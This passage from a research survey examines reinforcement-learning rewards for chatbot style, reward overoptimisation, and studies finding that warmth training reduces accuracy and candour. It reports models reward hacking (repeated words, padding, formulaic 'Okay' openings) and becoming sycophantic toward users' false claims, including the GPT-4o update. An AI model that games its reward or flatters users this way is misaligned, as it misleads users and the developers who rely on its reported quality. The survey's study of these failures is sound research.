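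| Reward | Consistent with a persona fact | Repeated words | Word overlap with real reply (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona consistency only | 34.0% | 36.2% | 16.3 |
| All four rewards | 14.1% | 9.6% | 20.8 |
| Fluency only | 0.5% | 12.2% | 12.8 |

The persona-only policy has by far the best consistency score, but the same inference model supplied both the reward and the score. That model evidently counted a string of repeated nouns as a statement about hunting, so part of the score came from reward hacking. The policy rewarded only for fluency produced replies that almost never reflected the persona. A term that works as a safeguard in a mixture of rewards can therefore be as damaging as a style score when it is the only reward.

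Human ratings of the complete system were more encouraging. Seven judges assessed 100 samples and found 52.7% of its replies consistent with the persona, up from 43.7% before reinforcement learning. Its rating for coherence, grammar and lack of repetition was 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.33 before. Mesgar and colleagues treat 3.50 and 3.33 as equivalent, which is still a good result because consistency improved noticeably without lowering this rating.

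### Rewards that relevance helps to earn

Some rewards for a single property also improved relevance. Sankar and Ravi (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Modeling Chit-Chat Dialog With Discrete Attributes*, wanted to stop a chatbot from giving dull replies. They listed common dull phrases, $\mathbb{S}$, and rewarded a reply $y$ for making those phrases unlikely as the other speaker's next turn:

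$$R(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|\mathbb{S}|}\sum_{d \in \mathbb{S}} \frac{1}{N_d}\log P(d \mid x, y).$$

$N_d$ is the number of tokens in phrase $d$. (The paper's printed formula lacks the minus sign, but its description implies one.) This score depends on the conversation and is plausibly linked to relevance, since a reply that makes no sense in context can prompt an answer like "i dont understand why."

In Sankar and Ravi's system, the policy chose only the type of reply, such as a question, a suggestion or an apology, and another part of the model turned that choice into words. They chose this design because earlier systems that used reinforcement learning to choose every word had tended to stop producing natural language. They also penalised changes to the network's weights, which kept the policy near its supervised starting point.

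Three judges compared 200 replies from before and after this training. They found the later replies more diverse in 54.7% of comparisons and less diverse in 28.5%, and more relevant in 43.3% and less relevant in 26.6%. The covariance explanation given earlier fits this joint gain well. Before training, eight stock phrases such as "i dont know how" accounted for about 56% of the sampled replies, and afterwards for about 15%. Because these phrases hardly responded to anything, replacing them could make the replies both more diverse and more relevant. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the restricted choices and the penalty on weight changes.

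Rewarding a bot for the user's reactions can also connect the reward to relevance. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on 14,232 logged pairs of user messages and bot replies. Their combined reward counted positive sentiment, laughter and long messages from users, along with the bot's own questions and how similar its replies were to what the user had said. Without a KL penalty, one bot asked a question in every turn and filled each reply to its limit of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the bots became polite and cheerful instead, and people rated them significantly higher overall. These bots drew more positive reactions from users than the model before reinforcement learning did, but their quality ratings were no better.

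The researchers also trained a bot on each reward separately, always with the KL penalty. The bot rewarded for users' positive sentiment was rated highest for both quality (2.47 out of 7) and relatedness to the conversation (2.42). The bot rewarded for semantic similarity to the user's message scored only 1.93 for quality and 2.11 for relatedness, even though its reward seems closer to relevance. A bot can raise its similarity by echoing the user, but it usually has to give a fitting reply to please them. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is only suggestive.

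The training algorithm can matter as much as the reward. A related project, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2019), rewarded bots whenever a reply contained both a question word and a question mark. A bot trained with ordinary REINFORCE, which adjusted the probabilities of individual words, learned to repeat a single question. A bot trained with a second algorithm, which also adjusted an internal vector representing the whole reply, learned to ask more varied questions. The REINFORCE bot scored higher on the reward, but people who chatted with the bots rated its quality at 2.39 out of 7, compared with 3.27 for the other.

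Saleh and colleagues then combined five rewards, hoping the mixture would be harder to exploit. The rewards were for positive sentiment, questions, similarity to the user's message, less repetition and less toxicity. With REINFORCE, the rating for how well replies responded to the user rose from 2.47 to 2.80, but diversity fell from 4.43 to 3.67. The total rating fell slightly with REINFORCE and rose slightly with the second algorithm, so the effects of the combined rewards still had to be checked for each algorithm.

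### What changed with large pretrained models

In most of the early successes, either a second term tied the policy to real conversation or the rewarded property was itself linked to relevance. Polite-RL and *MojiTalk* used likelihood losses as the second term, and the persona experiments used a naturalness reward. The penalty for inviting dull answers was a reward linked to relevance. The varied questions that Saleh and colleagues obtained are a partial exception, since a question mark has little to do with relevance and their loss had no likelihood term.

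Later systems start from fluent pretrained models, and a KL penalty towards the reference model often replaces the likelihood loss. The GRPO objective in *CPO* (2025), a study of role-playing dialogue, includes such a penalty. Designers can also train the policy on a fixed set of dialogues instead of letting it explore. *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends this for personas, on the grounds that policies that generate their own training replies degenerate without strong constraints on fluency. Human evaluators found that its method improved persona consistency and dialogue quality.

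Larger models can also keep up a persona for longer. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained with PPO stayed as consistent with their personas, or became more so, as conversations grew from 10 to 60 utterances, while models trained only on examples tended to drift. This result covers only consistency, the rewarded trait, and doesn't show whether the replies were relevant.

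*SpeakRL* (2025) used GRPO without a KL penalty to train a model to ask clarifying questions, and reports stable training and faster convergence. A language model judged the quality of the questions, and a good clarifying question has to address what the user left unclear, so this reward probably depended on relevance from the start. The reported stability also refers only to the reward curves, which cannot rule out that the model got worse in other ways.

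Sankar and Ravi's model gave stock replies more than half the time, so almost any move away from them was likely to help. A current model asked to be more playful usually starts with a relevant answer, which leaves less room for the kind of joint gain they found and more quality to lose. Its failures may also be harder to spot, because a capable model can get a high score from a flawed judge with fluent prose, whereas GPT could only repeat "hunting".

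## How quality rises and then falls as the score climbs

In the refund example, relevance rose under light training and fell under heavy training, while the cheerfulness score climbed throughout. Overall quality can follow the same pattern in real training runs. Researchers call the decline overoptimisation, meaning that further gains in the proxy reward lower quality. To find the turning point, they have to measure quality many times during a run, which is too expensive to do with human raters.

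### A large reward model in place of human raters

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" preference reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Next they trained GPT-3 policies by PPO to raise a proxy's score, and used the gold model only to check the result. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score typically rose and then fell.

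Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gain in gold score under reinforcement learning was then close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of a KL penalty, which was zero in most of the runs.) The slope is zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so the peak lies there. The whole gain has gone by $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

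With invented values of $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 0.90 standard deviations of the gold score. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.15 moves the peak to about 106 and raises the gain to 1.55. In the experiments, larger proxy reward models had a lower $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$, so a policy could train against them for longer before quality fell. The curve is probably inaccurate for very short training, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero.

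Gao and colleagues connect the two terms to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both have a normal distribution. When the proxy score rises by one point, the gold score then rises on average by

$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, the policy gets two-thirds of the improvement that the proxy score suggests. This noise makes the gain smaller but can't turn it into a loss. The researchers attribute the fall in quality mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their example is answer length, which can stop indicating quality once a policy starts padding its answers, as in *Echo-N1*. They associate this second kind of error with $\beta$, though they did not test the two explanations separately.

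One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-N sampling picks the reply with the highest proxy score. Among 10 replies, that was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a reply about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a reply about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole reply above "A sponge", so it too is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment.

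A KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as ending the run early would have done, but did not improve the gold score it reached at a given distance. This fits the earlier result that longer training and a weaker penalty have the same effect in the ideal case, though the researchers warn that the finding may depend on their settings. Policy size also had little effect on where the gold score peaked, which was at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less.

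Testing on new conversations doesn't reveal overoptimisation if the test uses the same reward model. In *Lecture 9* of an online course, Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting because the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, even on prompts it has never seen. Lambert also describes a check that Anthropic used, which needs no gold model. The company split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, trained the policy against one and scored it with both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to one preference model. The check would miss a bias present throughout the data, such as a preference for long replies.

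More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons, the highest gold score rose linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. On that line, going from 600 to 30,000 comparisons brings two-thirds of the total improvement, and the next 270,000 bring the remaining third. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model and left policy training to future work.

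### Length as the only reward

The proxies in these experiments were imperfect copies of the gold model. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, wrote their rewards by hand instead, which gives a cleaner test of training on a single attribute. Their simplest reward was the reply's word count divided by 100. They trained chat models on prompts from Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm, using PPO with a KL penalty for up to 5,000 steps. Every 500 steps, they scored the policy's replies to 805 other prompts with a 34-billion-parameter gold reward model.

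With length as the only reward, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the run. *A Long Way to Go* had reported more favourable results from length-only training, but Kim and Seo point out that its runs lasted at most 400 steps. Runs that short would have ended while quality was still rising.

Kim and Seo then added terms to the reward one at a time. Their full version treats open-ended prompts, such as how to make a good first impression, differently from closed-ended ones, such as how many films a series has:

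$$r = \begin{cases} L \cdot U \cdot Q & \text{for open-ended prompts} \\ U \cdot F(A) & \text{for closed-ended prompts.} \end{cases}$$

$L$ is the length reward and $U$ is the share of the reply's three-word sequences that are distinct. $Q$ is the reply's similarity to the prompt, measured with a text-retrieval model, $A$ is its similarity to a reference answer, and $F$ rescales $A$ to the range of $L$. GPT-4 sorted the prompts into the two types.

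The first two columns of numbers below give the rank correlation between the training reward and the gold score over each run. A value of 1 means the two always rose together. The other columns give the AlpacaFarm models' share of sentences that GPT-4 judged relevant, their win rate against an older OpenAI model, and their word overlap with reference answers on a separate set of language tasks.

| Reward | Correlation, Anthropic-HH | Correlation, AlpacaFarm | Relevant sentences | Win rate | Other tasks |
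|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 88.2% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| $L$ | −0.66 | −0.58 | 64.5% | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| $L \cdot U$ | 0.05 | 0.63 | 81.3% | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| $L \cdot U \cdot Q$ | 0.86 | 0.86 | 84.8% | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| Full version | 0.99 | 0.97 | 86.4% | 37.2% | 34.9 |

Penalising repetition made the eventual fall in the gold score smaller but did not prevent it. Also rewarding similarity to the prompt largely prevented the fall, though the evidence for this is weaker on AlpacaFarm. In an earlier version of the paper, Kim and Seo checked the policy only every 1,000 steps and judged that this term had not helped on that dataset. The full version of the reward gave the steadiest rise on both datasets.

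Similarity to the prompt failed as the only reward, and the gold score followed much the same course as with length alone. The combined terms worked because each restrained the others, and multiplying them probably helped. For example, suppose one reply has 300 words and a relevance of 0.2, another has 100 words and a relevance of 0.8, and neither contains repetition. With length counted in hundreds of words, multiplying length by relevance favors the more relevant reply, by 0.8 to 0.6, whereas adding them favors the longer one, by 3.2 to 1.8. When Kim and Seo added the terms instead of multiplying them, AlpacaFarm replies grew from 165 to 199 tokens on average, and the score on other tasks fell from 34.9 to 31.4.

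Distinguishing between the two types of prompt mattered most for closed-ended ones. Without this distinction, the policy answered a request for 10 names with more than 40. The distinction also explains much of the difference on the other tasks, where a short answer is often right. However, long replies score lower on word overlap with a short reference answer, so part of the fall from 34.9 to 7.4 reflects verbosity rather than lost ability.

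None of these rewards made replies more relevant than before training. Even the full version slightly lowered the share of relevant sentences, although its gold score rose throughout. Relevance can therefore fall slightly while a general quality score rises, and it can fall much further while a style score rises.

Whether training for length alone improved quality also depended on the benchmark. On one, the length-trained Anthropic-HH model won 67.5% of comparisons against its starting point, as judged by GPT-4 and counting ties as half. On another, which has follow-up questions, its rating fell from 3.9 to 3.4 out of 10. Kim and Seo see the first result as a sign that LLM judges favour long replies.

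When Kim and Seo extended training with the full reward to 10,000 steps on two stronger models, the gold score levelled off and fluctuated after about 5,000 steps for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger.

### A counselling model that kept saying "Okay"

A more recent experiment used a reward that a company might choose in practice. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward came from a preference reward model trained on about 30,000 pairs of replies, with preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. Training ran for 200 steps, with 16 replies to each of 32 conversations per step.

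The researchers tested the policy on MindEval, a benchmark in which it counsels 50 simulated patients for 10 turns each. An LLM judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. They also trained a second policy to write short stories, using a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories, and tested that policy on a creative-writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

| Training | Counselling: peak | Counselling: step 200 | Stories: peak | Stories: step 200 |
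|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, both benchmark scores peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. Between the peak and the last quarter of training, the rating for natural, unrepetitive language dropped by 0.77 points, from 3.29 to 2.52, which was about half of the total decline across the five counselling criteria. Clinical accuracy dropped by 0.12 and the therapeutic relationship by 0.25.

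The replies had become formulaic. On 1,000 conversations outside the training data, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. When one patient wrote that irritation had "kinda" taken over, the final policy recapped the patient's week, brought up a family brunch and offered three exercises. In the story task, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Repeated patterns also spread in the reasoning that the policy wrote before each story, even though the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

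A single reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores each reply separately is unlikely to penalise it. The harm comes from repeating the opening across replies, which the individual scores don't measure. Even a small preference for such openings can add up over many updates.

### Penalties written during training

To counter these patterns, Baldo and colleagues devised a method called Dynalize, which subtracts penalties from the reward and updates the list of penalties as training goes on. The list of penalties in force is called the buffer. An LLM judge counts how many of them a reply triggers, and the reward becomes

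$$s - \lambda k,$$

where $s$ is the reward model's score, $k$ is the judge's count and the weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. If a reply scores 1.6 but opens with filler and stacks several questions, two penalties reduce its reward to 0.6, and a plainer reply that scores 1.0 beats it.

A larger language model, the proposer, writes the penalties:

- Every five steps, it receives 32 recent replies with their scores, two from each of 16 groups, marked as above or below their group's average.
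- It looks for flaws that the reward model seems to favour in the high-scoring replies, and describes each so that a judge can recognise it in a single reply.
- A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two groups. A second check discards it if an existing penalty already covers the behaviour.
- At most one new penalty enters the buffer each time, and a penalty leaves when the sampled replies no longer trigger it.

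The proposer runs in the background, so training does not wait for it. It produced 20 penalties during the counselling run, including ones for stacked questions, menus of options and unrequested lectures on psychology. It produced 15 during the story run, including one for plots that escalate to a cosmic scale.

The method can act only on patterns that have already appeared. Under Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as it had before until a penalty explicitly covered it. If all 16 replies in a group trigger the same penalty, their advantages stay the same and the penalty has no effect. A penalty that could work well early on would therefore do little once the word it targets appears in almost every story.

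Dynalize finished at 3.80 in counselling, 0.43 above the run that used the reward model alone. Stopping that run at its peak of 3.69 could have closed much of the gap. Comparing the two runs at their peaks is fairer, and Dynalize then leads by 0.23. The researchers compared only one run of each kind, so chance may explain some of that lead.

GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, so its scores could have favoured replies that avoided what it had penalised. When two other models rescored the same conversations, Dynalize still led by 0.46 and 0.64 over the last quarter of training, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2, so the lead doesn't depend on one judge. But no clinician rated the results. This matters because the penalties could override a reward model trained on data from psychologists, and some concerned techniques that a counsellor might use on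 purpose, such as restating what the patient said.

### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

Baldo and colleagues tested whether the reward model would detect repeated openings if it could see the policy's earlier replies. They had the policy write up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average score was the reward. The benchmark score again rose and then fell under the reward model alone, but stayed high with Dynalize. The proposer found some of the same faults as before, including stacked questions.

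The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. From replies written during training, they built about 15,000 new pairs, each matching a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalty with one that did. Retraining on the old and new pairs together barely changed the reward model's test accuracy (78.6%, compared with 78.5% before). When a policy was trained against the retrained model, its quality still rose and then fell, but the fall came mostly from new faults. One was extreme brevity, such as ending a conversation with the single word "Night." The original reward model had encouraged padding, so the repair may have overcorrected.

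This was one round of retraining, and the new pairs covered only faults that the proposer had already named. Repeated rounds may do better. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the reward model several times in a simulation with a gold model. Overoptimisation decreased over the first three rounds, then levelled off without disappearing.

### From a general preference score to a style score

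The experiments by Gao et al. and Baldo et al. used rewards that estimate overall preference. Such a reward captures much of what makes an ordinary reply good, so an early rise in quality is expected. The later fall comes from errors in the estimate, which a larger reward model or more data can reduce.

Kim and Seo's length reward had no such errors, since length can be counted exactly. Quality still fell because the reward left out everything else. More data would not have improved the reward, so they had to add other terms to it. A judge of warmth makes errors and also leaves out other aspects of quality.

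The length-only run improved quality early on because length happened to correlate with quality at first. Training on a style score may not produce that initial rise, because warmth and relevance may already be negatively correlated in the reference model's responses. Developers therefore can't use the fitted curve to predict when training for warmth will start to reduce quality.

The counselling result is closer to style training than one would expect from a reward meant to cover the whole reply, because much of what spread was stylistic: an opening word, a way of asking questions and a habit of recapping. A judge of warmth alone would presumably allow such habits at least as much, but Baldo and colleagues did not test one.

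Dynalize might also work less well with a reward model that scores a single attribute. Its penalties remove faults, and it relies on the reward model to reward everything good about a reply. If that model scored only warmth, penalties could discourage gushing, but nothing would reward answering the question. The proposer would have to detect that replies weren't answering it and write a penalty for that. It did something similar in the multi-turn counselling run, where one of its 13 penalties was for replies that did not follow from the patient's last message.

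## What warm and human-like styles cost in accuracy and candour

A warm, relevant reply can still be wrong. Suppose the baker with the burnt loaf writes, "I think the oven was too cool, so I'll turn it up next time." A reply might praise this plan, but a hotter oven will burn the next loaf too. A relevance score could miss this error, so researchers who study warm and human-like styles measure accuracy and sycophancy directly. They have found real losses in accuracy and candour, but they disagree about how much of the loss the style itself causes.

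### Rubrics that reward agreement

In the most direct test with reinforcement learning, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared policies rewarded for each of 20 values with policies rewarded for its opposite. They used a neutral rubric for a 41st run.

Each policy then answered 3,328 test messages, each containing a claim that already had a label, such as invalid, contested or impossible to verify. A separate grader counted a reply as inappropriate agreement if it endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. The grader did not receive the training rubrics and matched human labels on about 92% of the examples used to check it.

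| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised (mean of 20 runs) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed (mean of 20 runs) | 36.93% |

The gap between emphasised and suppressed rubrics was 2.95 percentage points, with about two-thirds of it above the neutral run. The neutral run matters because many of the suppressing rubrics had the judge reward corrections and disagreement rather than just ignore the value. A comparison with those rubrics alone would therefore overstate the value's own effect.

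The gap was 0.34 points at step 10, 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. It was still growing steadily when training stopped, so the final figure depends as much on the length of the run as on the strength of the rubrics.

Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. Its rubric favoured replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". Social harmony had a gap of 3.97 points, and its rubric favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A policy that learned to agree under these rubrics met their criteria rather than fooling the judge, so the fault lay in how the rubrics defined the values. Claude Opus had written the rubrics from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, so a developer who generates rubrics automatically could make the same mistake without noticing.

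The researchers chose these 20 values to show the effect. They started from 3,602 values that earlier work had found in real conversations with AI. A language model rated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. For the highest-rated values, the model then predicted whether a judge who prized the value would prefer the more sycophantic of two replies. The final 20 came from the top 50. The experiment therefore shows that a pleasant-sounding value can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens.

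The wording of the rubrics seems to explain at least some of the mixed results for the 20 randomly chosen values. The rubric for self-expression, which increased inappropriate agreement, penalised replies that "fail to mirror the user's framing". The rubric for realistic expectations, which reduced it, penalised replies that left clearly unrealistic assumptions uncorrected.

The results for single values are less certain than the averages, because each rubric had only one training run. On a finer scale of agreement from 0 to 6, the confidence intervals of 38 of the 40 runs overlapped that of the neutral run, and only the runs that emphasised supportiveness and professional courtesy were clearly different. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, which is more convincing.

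### A reward for expressing feelings

A chatbot can also become more human-like by talking about its own feelings, without flattering anyone. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, used GRPO to train five small models to do this. They wrote 100 questions, such as "Do you fear death?", and trained the models on 90 of them. The model being trained wrote four answers to each question, and its original version scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it suggested desires, feelings or an inner point of view. The scoring prompt said to ignore logical consistency and the fact that the speaker was an AI.

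The researchers had noticed that extra training on any narrow task generally lowered a model's performance on other tasks. To separate this general damage from the effect of the style, they trained a second set of models with the sign of the reward reversed, and these models learned to give cold, machine-like answers. They paired each original run with a reversed run that started from the same initial values, and repeated every pair with five random seeds, for 50 runs in total.

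If training in both directions does similar general damage, subtracting one score from the other cancels it. The table gives the average difference in percentage points. A positive number means the models trained to express feelings scored higher than their counterparts trained in the opposite direction.

| Test | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
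| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | −1.89 | −0.54 | −0.56 | −1.40 | −0.87 |
| Correct answers in the sycophancy test | +0.78 | +0.21 | +0.45 | +0.28 | +1.57 |
| Bias test, ambiguous questions | −1.62 | −0.82 | −0.38 | −3.58 | −0.87 |
| Bias test, questions with a clear answer | +1.52 | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.44 | +0.48 |
| Changes its answer when challenged | −0.38 | −0.29 | +0.25 | +1.58 | +2.92 |

Truthfulness was lower in all five models. The differences were large compared with the variation between seeds but small in absolute terms, with models scoring between 46% and 57% on this test. Even with the control, it is unclear where the difference comes from, because a one-point gap could mean that expressing feelings made a model less truthful than the original or that the reversed training made its partner more truthful.

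The choice of checkpoints could have exaggerated the losses. For four of the models, Ishikawa and colleagues chose forward-trained versions that had moved further from the original, as measured by KL divergence, than their reversed partners. They did this to avoid making the human-like models look too good. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B, whose forward version had moved less than its reversed partner but still had the largest loss of truthfulness, so extra distance from the original does not explain its result.

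The sycophancy test asked factual questions in four forms: the user gave no opinion, suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. The models trained to express feelings had a higher share of correct answers, which the researchers interpret as better resistance to misleading opinions. However, these models also gave an explicit answer more often, and only replies with an explicit answer could be counted as correct. For Llama, the share of replies with an explicit answer rose from 52.2% in the reversed models to 54.2% in those trained to express feelings, and the share with the correct answer rose from 32.9% to 34.5%. Among the explicit answers, 63.1% were correct in the reversed models and 63.7% in the others. In the remaining four models, this proportion differed by less than half a point in either direction.

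The models therefore seem to have become more willing to commit to an answer, with little change in how often that answer was right. This would also explain the bias results. The text of the ambiguous questions does not give enough information to decide, so a model that commits to an answer gets them wrong, but willingness to answer helps when the text does settle the matter.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret because it counts all changed answers, whether the change corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer. After the model had answered, the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Gemma and Llama changed their answers more often if they had learned to express feelings, but this made little difference for the Qwen models.

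### Warmth learned from examples

The largest reported losses come from an experiment that used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example replies, rather than reinforcement learning. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They trained five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

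The researchers tested each model on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The warm models made more errors on all four, by between 4.9 points for trivia and 8.6 for medicine. The average increase was 7.43 points, from original error rates of 4% to 35%. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.)

Adding a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question changed the size of the gap:

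| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.43 |
| Question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 |

A test that contains only plain questions would therefore underestimate the loss of accuracy and candour in a companion or counselling chatbot, whose users often write when they are upset.

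Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on mathematics and general knowledge, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a general loss of safeguards was not the cause. Their replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

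For the most important control, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Across the test conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. Fine-tuning on these conversations evidently did not necessarily reduce accuracy in these three larger models. The control does not isolate warmth perfectly, because cold replies may differ from warm ones in other ways, such as directness.

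Supervised fine-tuning has no scorer for the model to exploit, so reward hacking can't explain these losses. The rewriting didn't deliberately add errors either, although the researchers compared only 50 rewritten replies with the originals. They suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations models first learn from, and that people who rate replies may have rewarded warmth over correctness. Training a model to sound warm could then also bring out a habit of not contradicting people. This resembles the covariance argument, in which training on cheerfulness also favours whatever else the cheerful replies have in common.

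A developer can't avoid the loss of accuracy just by replacing a warmth reward with warm examples. Telling three of the original models to be warm also sometimes reduced their accuracy, but less consistently and by smaller amounts than training did.

### How much of the loss comes from warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data may have caused much of the decline in accuracy. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and used them to train three models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three subjects that both studies tested.

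| Test | Llama: unchanged tone | Llama: warm | Qwen: unchanged tone | Qwen: warm | DeepSeek: unchanged tone | DeepSeek: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medical knowledge | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original tone and 5.9 with the warm one. Warmth itself may have lowered accuracy on trivia for Llama and Qwen, but overall these models lost accuracy whether or not the replies were warm.

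The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on models with at least 32 billion parameters, but the model that lost general knowledge was their 8-billion-parameter one. Small models may forget more during fine-tuning, which would hide any added effect of warmth. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and relied partly on multiple-choice questions, whereas the *Nature* study scored free-text answers. A model that picks the right option from a list might still soften the truth when it writes a reply.

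The second study's sycophancy test also could not easily have detected an increase, because the original Llama model already agreed with the user's stated view in more than 96% of cases.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. After training on warm replies to these examples, Llama lost no accuracy on misconceptions, trivia or medical knowledge, and the other two models lost at most 3 points. This is good evidence that a model can learn a warmer style with little loss of factual accuracy if the training data suit its tasks.

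Candour held up less well. After the same warm training, honesty fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. A version that was warm only when giving emotional support, and firm or professional elsewhere, did better for all three models. Its honesty fell by 8 points for Llama and 6 for DeepSeek, but rose by 20 for Qwen. MASK has only 125 questions and its scores also changed a lot in the earlier runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain. This experiment, too, had no version with an unchanged tone.

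The researchers also found less evidence that emotional messages reduce warm models' accuracy more than the originals'. Adding emotional remarks to trivia questions lowered accuracy by 5 points for the warm Llama and 4 for the original. For DeepSeek, the drop was 1 point for the warm version and 4 for the original. These models were trained on the better-matched data, so the larger effect of sadness in the *Nature* study may depend on how the model became warm.

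In their only test of reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on a reward for empathy, with additional terms for length and quality. Empathy rose, but factual recall and honesty fell, and the model became slightly more sycophantic. This was a single run with no neutral or reversed control, so it can't show how much of the loss came from training for empathy.

Papers that introduce empathy rewards may not include tests for losses in accuracy or candour. *PERM* (2026) describes a reward that scores empathy from the viewpoints of the supporter, the person seeking support and a bystander. Models trained on it improved by more than 10% on tests of emotional intelligence and everyday conversation, and over 70% of participants in a user study preferred them. These are real gains in empathy, but none of the three evaluations measures whether the sympathetic replies are true.

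### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had tried to improve the model's default personality but had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and the replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

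A few days later, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing rewards for properties such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

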